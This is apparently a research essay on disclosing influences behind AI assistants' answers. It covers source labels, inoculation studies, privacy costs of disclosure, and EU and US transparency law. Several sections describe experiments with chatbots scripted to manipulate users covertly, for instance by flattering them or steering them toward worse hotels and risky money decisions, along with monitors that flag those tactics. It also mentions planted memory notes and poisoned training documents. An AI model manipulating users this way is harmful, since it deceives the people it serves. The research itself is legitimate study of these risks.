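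Other researchers have not always found the effect. Bradshaw and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings left belief in unlabelled false headlines unchanged but lowered belief in true ones. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* found no sign of the effect for source labels, but the test was weak because labels that people overlook cannot change how they read unlabelled tweets.

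An assistant that labels some sources risks implying that the rest are independent, more than that they are accurate. A user used to seeing "Russian state media" beside Sputnik might assume that an outlet that ownership labels miss, such as bb.lv in Latvia, is independent. Platforms have failed to label even some outlets that a state owns openly. According to NM Political Report, YouTube labelled the news channels of China Central Television but not four of its sports and entertainment channels, and did not label several Russian-owned talk shows that discussed historical events.

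Adding "TRUE" stamps to some headlines cut the share of people who thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check from 38.3% to 16.0%. An assistant could likewise mark each source as state-owned, checked with no state owner found, or unchecked. But the stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that lacked one, as the last row of the table shows. A small local newspaper that nobody had yet checked would be at the same disadvantage.

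### Claims that outlast trust in their source

A label may come too late even if people notice and understand it. Psychologists have repeatedly found that when people learn that the evidence for a belief was worthless, they still hold the belief more strongly than they did before they saw the evidence. If an assistant mentions that a restaurant failed a hygiene inspection, then adds that the report came from a rival's website, the user may accept the correction and still eat somewhere else.

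Warnings reduce this continued influence without removing it, and specific warnings work better than general ones. Even a blunt warning can fail. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, first suggesting an answer 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Students given high suggestions still answered about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those given low ones, and the disclosures made no significant difference, though the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

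The timing of a label seems to matter. In research that Bradshaw and colleagues review, a "disputed" flag reduced belief in a false claim when people saw the flag first, but not when they had already seen the claim. That counts against putting doubts late in an answer, as Meta AI did in its answer about the Ukrainian soldiers in France. Naming the source before the claim, in the same sentence, gives readers that information first without relying on a disclosure at the top of the page, which readers have been found to overlook.

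People also rate advertising claims as truer when they have seen them before, even though they know that advertisers want to persuade them. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, but found no such effect when people were concentrating on whether the claims were accurate. An assistant that repeats a doubtful claim in order to qualify it could make the claim more believable, so it would do better to state the claim once, with its source.

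If an assistant discovers during a conversation that an earlier source was a front, labeling the old link is unlikely to undo its effect. The assistant should revisit its conclusion and tell the user what remains of it without that source, for example that it now has no evidence that the restaurant failed an inspection.

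## Inoculation against manipulation

Labels and corrections tend to work better when people see them before the claim. Inoculation prepares people for a kind of manipulation even earlier, before they see any particular message, so nobody has to find out who is behind the message. That could make it useful when nobody can trace an influence on an assistant's answer. But researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves people's judgment or only makes them more suspicious.

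### How inoculation is supposed to work

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it makes antibodies. McGuire reasoned that a weak attack on a belief would likewise prompt people to work out a defence they could use later against stronger attacks. He tested this on students, using "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that few people have ever had to defend them.

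A modern inoculation first warns people that someone may try to mislead them, so that they want to resist. It then shows them a weakened example of manipulation and explains what is wrong with it. In some versions, people also practise by writing the rebuttal or producing the manipulation themselves.

Learning to recognise manipulation techniques helps people judge arguments, but source labels are more useful for claims they have to take on trust. Suppose an article argues that a city must either close its libraries or go bankrupt. A reader who has learned about false dichotomies can ask what other choices the city has without knowing who wrote the article. A source label might reveal that a property developer funds the website, but only if somebody has traced the money. The label is more useful if the article just states that the libraries lost £2 million last year, because that claim contains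 no trick to recognise and the reader has to decide whether to trust the source.

A warning about manipulation can have unintended effects. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of experiments in which people learned that someone was about to try to persuade them. People resisted if the subject mattered to them, or once they had received the message. When they cared less about the subject, the warning moved them towards the persuader's position before they had heard the message. Wood and Quinn conclude that a warning can threaten people's self-image as well as their opinions. Agreeing early may spare them from feeling easily led. An assistant's warning would usually appear with the message, when people are more likely to resist.

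### Short videos in experiments and on YouTube

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five 90-second cartoons made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each taught viewers to recognize one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. The examples were harmless and funny, including one from the television series *Family Guy*.

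In six controlled experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either a video about freezer burn or a cartoon about a manipulation technique, then rated ten invented social media posts. Some posts used the technique and others made a similar point without it. The cartoons improved people's ability to tell which posts used the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They had less effect on people's judgements of which posts were trustworthy (0.10 to 0.44) and which posts they would share (0.10 to 0.34), and the smallest of these gains were not statistically significant.

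The team also ran two of the cartoons as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of them saw a headline, such as one claiming that the country must either improve its schools or deal with crime, and picked the technique it used from four options. They chose correctly about 5% more often than similar users who had not seen a cartoon. Across 22,632 answers, the effect was slightly smaller than the minimum the team had set in advance as meaningful. Each view cost about five cents, so even a small benefit might be worth paying for. But every headline in the test used a technique, so people who had only become more inclined to see tricks in any headline would also have scored better.

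Recognising a technique when a researcher asks about it is also easier than noticing it unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues tested whether the skill carries over to ordinary scrolling and found little benefit (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, 2025). McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues had better results with 2,430 people in the UK who used a simulated social network (*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, 2023). Inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation more than tags marking posts as false did, though the tags did not identify who was behind the posts.

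### How quickly the benefit fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed 11,759 people. One group read a text about the scientific consensus on climate change before seeing a misleading petition that disputed it. Others watched the cartoon about emotional language or played *Bad News*, an online game in which players build a following by spreading invented stories. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The outcomes differed, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

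| Format | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The video figures come from the last and largest of three video experiments. In line with these figures, the paper's abstract states that videos can work for a month, but its discussion states that videos, like the game, lose their significant effect within two weeks. The duration of the videos' effect is therefore less certain than the table implies.

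The team also tested three boosters nine days after the video. A new video that explained the technique again without a warning produced the 0.44 in the table. Repeating the original video gave 0.25, and a video that only reminded people of the threat gave 0.26, hardly better than no booster. How much people remembered of the lesson predicted lasting resistance better than how motivated they felt. A permanent banner under a chat saying that AI can manipulate people resembles the threat reminder, so it probably would not do much to help people remember an earlier lesson.

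### Better judgement or more suspicion

Many trials of inoculation games measured success by how far people's trust in false stories fell. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, object that trust in true stories might fall as well. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguish true stories from false ones and how much they trust stories overall.

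Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader sees 100 true and 100 false headlines. Before playing a game, the reader believes 80 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. Afterwards the reader believes only 20 of the false ones, which looks like a success, but also only 60 of the true ones. The reader judges 140 of the 200 headlines correctly both times. The theory describes this with four quantities:

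- H, the hit rate, is the share of true headlines that the reader believes.
- F, the false alarm rate, is the share of false headlines that the reader believes.
- d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures discrimination, the ability to tell true from false. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) ≈ 0.84.
- B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF] measures response bias. It runs from −1 for someone who believes everything to 1 for someone who believes nothing.

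Before the game, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or 1.09. Afterwards it is 0.25 − (−0.84), which is also 1.09. The last row of the table shows what a real improvement would look like.

| Invented reader | H | F | d′ | AUC | B″D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.78 | −0.45 |
| More suspicious | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Better at judging | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.88 | 0 |

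AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a reader rates a random true headline as more credible than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The AUC figures in the table, like d′, are based on the assumption that the credibility of true and false headlines follows two bell curves of equal width. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham prefer to calculate AUC directly from people's ratings, which avoids that assumption.

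Researchers reanalysed five published papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19. One of the papers, *Good News about Bad News*, had reported in 2020 that *Bad News* improved judgements of false stories by 0.60 standard deviations. In the reanalysis, players barely improved at telling true stories from false ones (AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.75) and mainly became more suspicious of stories in general (B″D rose from 0.07 to 0.24). In the largest dataset, with 13,564 players, AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but that study had no control group. AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among *Go Viral!* players, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 in a control group, so part of the gain may have come from taking the test twice.

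Four research teams then repeated the 2020 experiment with more true stories, as *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes. The game lowered belief in false tweets every time, but it lowered belief in true ones as much or nearly as much.

A common measure of "discernment" subtracts the average rating of false stories from that of true ones. This does not fully solve the problem because, as Higham and colleagues point out, a change in bias can alter this gap too. Suppose the invented reader had started out more trusting, believing 95 of the true headlines and 71 of the false ones, a gap of 24. If becoming more suspicious brought those numbers down to 80 and 40, the gap would grow to 40 even though d′ stayed at about 1.09. Roozenbeek and colleagues used this kind of measure for their cartoons, so the objection also applies to their controlled experiments.

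### The reply from inoculation researchers

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) responded to the critics by using the critics' own method to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more suspicious in general.

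This is much more data than the critics used, but Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that it all comes from the research group's own studies. For example, if the group's false stories were unrealistically easy to spot, all 33 experiments could share that flaw. Stafford still moved towards thinking that inoculation works, but pointed to an independent 2024 study in which it made people more sceptical and no better at telling true stories from false ones. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) used the design of an earlier study that had reported an improvement, and found no evidence that the game helped people judge Indian headlines.

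The case for the videos is stronger than the case for the games, because the failed replications concern *Bad News*. But the games may be fixable. A game about inventing false stories gives players little practice at recognising true ones. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that players become better at telling true from false when the game includes exercises that show them whether they judged correctly.

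### Inoculation against a manipulative chatbot

Few experiments have tested inoculation against manipulation by AI. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching AI literacy by letting people experience an AI's failures instead of only reading about them. Orchinik and Rand tested general warnings, which are the first part of an inoculation, without a worked example.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared lessons before a conversation with warnings during it. In the study, 150 Americans planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used five manipulative techniques. For example, it flattered people and praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Some participants first learned about the techniques from a cartoon dog. For others, whenever a separate AI model detected a technique during the chat,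 the dog barked and named it.

| Help that participants received | Share of manipulative suggestions they followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% |
| Lesson beforehand, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect, cutting the share who chose the worse hotel from 50% to 13%. Each group had just 30 people, too few to show that a warning works better than a lesson, and the lessons may well have helped. Four-fifths of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings did not change that.

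*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that disclosed both the manipulation technique and the motive behind it. 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief, for instance by nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the manipulative replies, and participants could open a reply to see the highlighted phrase, the name of the tactic and a description of the hidden aim. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people who saw no notices.

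That is a reduction of 78%. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a reduction of about 50% when they showed people a chatbot's instructions, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Nobody saw only the tactic or only the aim, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The chatbot's aim was always harmful, so the experiment cannot show whether the notices would have made people less likely to follow good advice. People who saw the notices disputed the substance of the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives. Naming a motive may therefore have led them to examine the argument, which is what inoculation is meant to achieve.

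These notices were possible because the chatbot wrote down its tactic and aim before each reply, and the interface could read that plan. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the two judges agreed only moderately with each other. The detector in *AI Watchdog* matched the experiment's script about 80% of the time, but the chatbot in that experiment had instructions to manipulate people in quite obvious ways, while Smith and colleagues had deliberately made theirs subtler. A browser extension that monitors someone else's assistant would face the harder task of detecting tactics from the text alone.

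### What an assistant should do

An assistant that knows where a claim comes from should name the origin first. That information applies directly to the claim the user is reading, and the user doesn't have to remember an earlier lesson to use it. Lessons about manipulation techniques are a weaker substitute, partly because an assistant's prose rarely contains the signs they teach people to look for. If an assistant summarises an inflammatory article in its usual even tone, it removes the emotional language but keeps the claim. A user trained to distrust outrage might find the summary more credible than the original.

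The assistant has read the original, however, so it can describe the technique as well as the source. For the library article, it could write: "A site funded by a property developer says the city must close its libraries or go bankrupt, but the article doesn't consider any other savings." Knowing who funds the site helps the user judge the source. The article's failure to consider other savings is a reason to doubt the argument no matter who made it, so the assistant can point that out even when the funding is unknown.

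When an influence comes from training, the assistant can usually do neither. Teaching could help if it covered the errors that assistants make, such as treating copies of one report as independent reports or presenting one government's account as settled. A lesson could ask people to find one of these errors in an answer, then tell them whether they were right. It should also include sound answers, so that people practise trusting those too. Schools, libraries or consumer groups would be better placed to give such lessons than the assistant itself, because an operator with a sponsor could leave its own tricks out of the lessons.

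## What disclosure would reveal about people

If an assistant names who is behind a claim, users don't have to spot the manipulation themselves. But someone must first collect information about the source, and collecting or sharing it can harm people who had no part in the influence.

### People in the training text

The tool that matches OLMo models' answers to their training documents does little harm when the subject is famous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, gives the example of an answer about the singer Celine Dion, for which the tool finds training text containing her date and place of birth. If a user instead asked about a nurse who once described her divorce on a forum, the same search could bring up her post. This could happen even if she had deleted the post years ago, because the developer would still have a copy.

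Models can also reveal such text without a search tool. *Leak It* (2026) measured how much training text two families of open models reproduce word for word, including personal identifiers. It found that averages understate how exposed individual documents are, so a model can look safe overall while a few people's details are easy to recover.

Methods that estimate influence carry a different risk. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) demonstrated it with systems that explain a prediction by showing the training records behind it. Someone who already has a person's record can enter it and ask for an explanation. If the same record comes back, it was in the training data. When each explanation showed five records, this test exposed a quarter of the records in each dataset on average, and two-thirds of those in a hospital dataset. Finding a person's record in a hospital's data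 may be enough to reveal that they were a patient.

People with unusual records are probably the most exposed. *WaKA* (2024) notes that privacy risk is often higher for records with high self-influence, meaning a large effect on the model's error for that same record. The earlier model with one weight, trained on 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, shows why. The gradient of the loss is 2 for each 0 and −8 for the 10. Because the Hessian is 1, the size of one example's influence on the loss for another is the product of their gradients, ignoring the sign:

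| Example entered | Influence of each 0 | Influence of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 10 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 8 × 8 = 64 |

The 10 comes first no matter which example the user enters. In hospital data, the equivalent might be the only patient with a rare disease, whose record would keep appearing in explanations of other people's results.

For large language models, these estimates are probably too rough to single out one person so reliably. A word-for-word search is riskier because it can confirm that a particular sentence is in the data. A developer could mask names and addresses in the results, or show only who published a document. Users could then no longer check the passage themselves, but they would still learn, for example, that a state news agency had published matching text, which is usually what matters for judging an influence.

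### Records about the user

An assistant needs records about a user to explain why it tailored an answer to them. ChatGPT lists "Sources" under some personalised answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, these can include past chats, saved memories, files and emails from a connected account, though the list may not show every factor.

The records an AI system keeps about its users can be more sensitive than they expect. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had saved 96% of them without an explicit request. About 35% of the users had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless asked. The 35% figure is approximate because an AI model classified the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

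*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that ChatGPT's memory turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. Someone who once asked about a headache might get advice meant for a person with chronic migraines. If this user were shown the memory, they could correct it.

On a shared account, someone else may read the disclosure first. For *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), Song, Lee and colleagues interviewed 36 people in Korea who shared chatbot accounts. Thirty admitted opening other people's chats, including a parent who read what a child had written about their feelings after a scolding. Some people avoided sensitive subjects, and one used a separate free account for personal questions. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so the proportion who open others' chats may be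 different elsewhere.

Those readers had to open a chat, often deliberately, but a note about memory could appear to someone who wasn't snooping. For example, a father who asks for a dinner recipe might read that the answer took account of a conversation about an eating disorder. The assistant could instead mark the answer as personalised and show the details only after the person who wrote the memory had confirmed their identity. This would require separate profiles within the account. Some users would never open the details, but they would at least know from the mark that there was something to ask about.

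Shared links create a similar problem. Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that chats users had shared by link appeared in Google results. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) found privacy risks in 8% of 100,342 shared conversations with three chatbots. OpenAI leaves memory sources out of shared links, so a link doesn't expose an email as well as the chat. The recipient then can't tell that the answer was tailored to someone else, but a short note could disclose this without revealing what the tailoring was based on.

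If a company plants a note in an assistant's memory, such as the one favouring Relecloud, showing the user the date and the words "saved from a link, not typed by you" would be enough to raise suspicion. The assistant doesn't need to store which page the user was visiting, because the note includes the name of the company that benefits.

### Watching accounts to find campaigns

Investigators can rarely tell from one article that it belongs to a coordinated campaign. They have to connect it to others, which means examining people's accounts when the campaign uses social media or chatbots. AI companies have unusually direct evidence, because some propagandists type their plans into a chatbot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports and to write code for logging in to social media automatically. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI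 Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked for help with status reports. OpenAI concluded that the reports were part of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

A company that can read a propagandist's conversations can also read everyone else's. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that every provider in the study can give people access to consumers' chats for purposes that include enforcing rules against abuse. Only Gemini warns users about this prominently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) points out that campaigns tend to use several platforms at once. More complete detection would therefore require companies to share information about their users.

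The public sees little of this evidence. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) named the organisation that the accounts had promoted, the International Burke Institute, but described the accounts only as a cluster originating in Russia. Keeping the chats private protects anyone OpenAI has misjudged, but outsiders then have to take the attribution largely on trust. OpenAI sometimes states its doubts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reported that an account had posted the same images as an earlier Chinese operation, but called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

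Publishing the evidence behind an investigation can cause more harm than the investigation itself. In 2018, the Belgian non-profit EU DisinfoLab studied tweets about a scandal involving an aide to France's president. It used data on 55,000 Twitter users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four political groups, acknowledging that one group contained false positives. When critics attacked the study, the organisation and one of its researchers put the raw data online to show it was sound. Some of the files included the users' biographies.

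More than 240 people complained. In *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), Belgium's data protection regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, fined the organisation €2,700 and the researcher €1,200. One of the aggravating factors was that the data concerned political opinions and sexual orientation. The regulator thought the organisation and the researcher should have replaced names with pseudonyms, removed the biographies and limited access to identified recipients. Outside experts could still check an attribution under a confidentiality agreement, though the public would have to trust them.

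Assistants can often avoid this surveillance because they mostly need to judge websites. To discount five copies of one article, an assistant can compare the texts and their dates without finding out who posted them or monitoring anyone's account. This comparison would miss campaigns whose members write original articles.

### Labels that accuse the wrong people

In November 2025, X began showing where accounts were based. *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (Axios, 2025) reports that some prominent accounts posing as American Trump supporters seemed to be run from abroad. That was useful to know, although Axios notes that the owners may have wanted a share of X's advertising revenue rather than political influence.

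The same feature listed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, as being in Poland. Middle East Eye's *Gaza journalist falsely accused of 'fake reporting' by Israel* (2025) reports that Israel's foreign ministry posted a screenshot of the label and called reporting from Gaza "fake & not reliable". Dalloul responded with a video of himself among ruined buildings. Some people then accused him of using a green screen, according to Misbar's *How Israeli Propagandists Used X's Location Feature to Target Gaza Journalist* (2025). X had warned that travel or a VPN, which can disguise a user's location, might affect the result, but the warning did not appear in the screenshots.

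Errors like this are hard to avoid when campaigns are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of 10,000 pages belong to campaigns. A detector catches 95% of these pages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Campaign pages flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Innocent pages flagged: 9,900 × 0.01 = 99
- Chance that a flagged page belongs to a campaign: 95/194, or about 49%

The detector classifies almost 99% of pages correctly, but slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. That share depends heavily on the subject. In a data void where 30% of pages belonged to campaigns, the same detector would flag 2,850 campaign pages and 70 others, so 98% of its flags would be right.

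A second check would also help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 of the 95 campaign pages and one of the 99 innocent pages would remain flagged. But a reviewer who relies on the same misleading clues will probably repeat many of the detector's mistakes. Better clues might include login records or private messages, so a more accurate label could require intruding more on people's privacy.

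### What the GDPR gives each side

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, helps users find out what an assistant has stored about them. Dash's participants used its right of access, in Article 15, to obtain the ChatGPT histories they donated. But this right covers only data about the person who asks, so it applies to a memory about that person's health but not to a bank's instruction to favour its own loans or the articles behind an answer about Ukraine. The provider must also respect other people's rights when it hands over the data, which matters when several people have used the same account.

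The GDPR also protects people whom an investigator or an assistant might label. Under Article 14, an organisation that gets someone's data from another source must normally tell that person. People can also ask an organisation to correct inaccurate data about them. EU DisinfoLab argued that its data was already public, but the Autorité de protection des données ruled that public posts are still personal data and that anyone who reuses them needs a legal basis.

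The law does allow some investigations. The regulator accepted that EU DisinfoLab could use a journalism exemption to study the tweets without telling their authors first, since a warning might have compromised the work. It refused to extend the exemption to the raw files, because nobody had weighed the public interest against the harm to each person. Software that automatically labelled thousands of individuals could face the same objection. The exemption came from a 1992 Belgian law that still applied at the time of the study. A law that took effect afterwards limits it to those who follow a code of journalistic ethics.

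### Ways to disclose less

The simplest protection is to label organisations but not individuals. The GDPR does not protect companies or governments, and a label on a state broadcaster reveals nothing about anyone's private life. This rule would miss campaigns that work through paid influencers or invented people, and a one-person blog would need the same care as a personal account. An assistant could make an exception for people a public authority has already named, such as the sanctioned founder of the company behind the Pravda network.

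Aggregate reports can disclose some influences without identifying the people behind them. For example, a developer could publish what share of its answers about an election cited suspected campaign accounts, without naming the accounts. Users could not tell from such a report whether a particular answer was affected. This makes aggregate reports less useful for retrieved pages than for training data, whose influence on a single answer nobody can trace reliably anyway.

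If an assistant labels a suspected source, it should state how likely the label is to be right. In the invented example, that is 49%, not the detector's 95% catch rate. With odds this low, it should not accuse anyone, but it could still tell the user that it found the claim on only a few sites and could not confirm that they were independent. It should also put any doubt in the label itself. "Connected through Poland, possibly by VPN" would have been harder to misuse than a country name with the warning elsewhere. However, users may ignore a cautious label that tells them very little.

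People also need a way to contest a label. Dalloul could respond because X's label was public, but an assistant might call a blogger a propagandist in thousands of private conversations without the blogger finding out. The developer would have to notify the people it labels, or let them look themselves up.

People who are wrongly labeled may have to give up more privacy to clear their names. Muhammad Smiry, a Gaza journalist quoted by Soch Fact Check, explained that X had placed him in Indonesia because his brother there had access to his account. Developers could reduce the damage by suspending a label while they review a complaint, but a real influence campaign could also complain and keep its label off until an election was over.

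## What the law already requires

Other laws cover some of the influences that the GDPR's right of access does not. Lawmakers wrote most of them to address impersonation, advertising or copyright, so a user may learn a lot about one influence on an answer and nothing about another.

### Knowing that it is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. A provider is a company that offers an AI system under its own name, so a travel site with its own branded assistant will often count as one. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

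A recent amendment to the Act did not change this duty. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, and gave companies with existing generative systems four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start adding machine-readable marks to their output. These marks help software recognise AI-generated content, but they don't identify its sources.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a line in the terms and conditions is not enough to inform people that they are talking to an AI, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, which rules out the denials that Gausen and colleagues got from models with human personas. Riskier uses, such as financial or health advice, will probably need repeated reminders.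 But all these notices cover only the fact that the chatbot is an AI, and an identity label made no detectable difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

Under one passage in the guidelines, AI agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things should also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". An agent that phones a restaurant would have to say that it is an AI calling for a particular customer. If the same rule covered a bank's assistant that arranges loans, customers would learn that it acts for the bank, but not that the bank had told it to recommend a more expensive loan.

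This passage of the guidelines may not hold up if challenged. The guidelines are not binding, and they interpret a sentence of Article 50 that requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how much more that sentence covers.

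Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The label reveals only that an AI wrote the text. The European Commission does not count a chatbot's news summary as published if only the user who asked for it can see it. An assistant's answer about the war in Ukraine therefore needs no label, but a news website that published the same text without review would have to label it.

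### Who paid for a political message

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on how to implement transparency and targeting of political* (2025) describes a notice, one click away, that lists who funded the advertisement and where they are based.

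A campaign that uses personal data to choose its audience must also give each recipient enough information to understand the logic behind the targeting, keep records of its methods and assess their risks every year, according to the EU regulation's recitals. It needs each person's explicit consent, separate from any other consent, and may not target anyone it knows to be at least a year under voting age. If these rules applied to a campaign chatbot, a user might learn that a housing group paid for it and that it contacted them because they rent.

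Sources disagree about whether these rules apply to AI chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation does not govern them. It has no rules specifically for chatbots, and an assistant that answers a question about a party without being paid is not advertising. But the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) notes that it applies to any medium. The regulation's definition of political advertising includes spreading a message by any means on behalf of a political actor, as well as paid messages designed to influence a vote or a new law. If a party pays for a chatbot to promote its candidate, the promotion seems to fit this definition, though a court could read it more narrowly.

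The regulation does little about LLM grooming. A state that hides its connection to a website will not publish a notice naming itself as the sponsor, and a company whose assistant finds the site's articles in a search has not agreed to carry an advertisement. Strict rules can also lead platforms that would have labelled political advertisements to refuse them instead. Google and Meta stopped accepting them in the EU before the regulation took full effect, citing the difficulty of complying.

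### What went into the training data

The AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The summaries must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

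Under the template, a company must name the large public datasets it used, describe its licensed and private data in general terms, and give the total amount of data in broad bands. For text that it collected itself from the web, it must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content supplied, or fewer if it is a small company.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a similar document from developers who offer generative AI to Californians. The document must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, with their sources or owners, their approximate size and when the developer collected them. The developer must also disclose whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether it bought or licensed them. The law doesn't require a list of websites, so a developer may be able to describe billions of pages in a few words.

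A user would learn little from either document about the Chinese state media articles in CulturaX, for example. A developer that trained a model on CulturaX would have to name the dataset but not analyse its contents, so a user who read the name would not learn that it included state media text. If the developer had collected the same pages itself, the European list might include the larger government and news sites. But most copies of the articles were on other sites, and listing a forum or blogging service would not show that it hosted some of them.

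The European list is more useful to investigators, who could check it for sites in the Pravda network. Some of those sites may publish enough to make the top 10%. A match would show that a developer had collected the propaganda, but not that it had changed any answer. The list would not expose a few hundred poisoned documents, because a small website hosting them would fall below the threshold, and a big one would appear only as a name that investigators already expected to see.

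The European duty to publish these summaries mainly helps copyright holders and others with a legal interest find out whether a company used their work. A list of domains is a reasonable start for that purpose, but the summaries were never meant to explain individual answers.

### Paid recommendations

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the ban applies when someone recommends a product. If the person has a connection to the seller that customers would not expect, and it could affect how much weight they give the recommendation, the connection must be disclosed. Such connections include payment, free products and commissions.

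The disclosure has to be "difficult to miss" and easy to understand, and online it should be unavoidable. The small "Sponsored" link that many people missed in Tang's chatbot experiment would probably not meet this standard. The standard would probably also not be met if a tool labels an affiliate link but an agent leaves out the label when it writes its answer, though it is less clear whether the tool's owner or the company behind the agent would be to blame.

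The guides do not mention AI assistants, and they describe an endorser as someone who is or appears to be a person, group or institution. That probably makes little difference to a travel site that takes money from an airline. Customers could reasonably take the assistant's recommendation as the site's own opinion, and hiding the payment could be deceptive even without an endorsement. Michael Atleson, then a lawyer at the FTC, took this view in *The Luring Test* (2023), a post on the agency's blog, writing that people should know if an AI product steers them towards a company because of a commercial relationship. The post was staff guidance, so it does not bind the courts.

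By this standard, many of the answers in Wu's experiment would have been unlawful if a real travel site had given them to customers, because they mentioned a sponsored alternative without disclosing the sponsorship.

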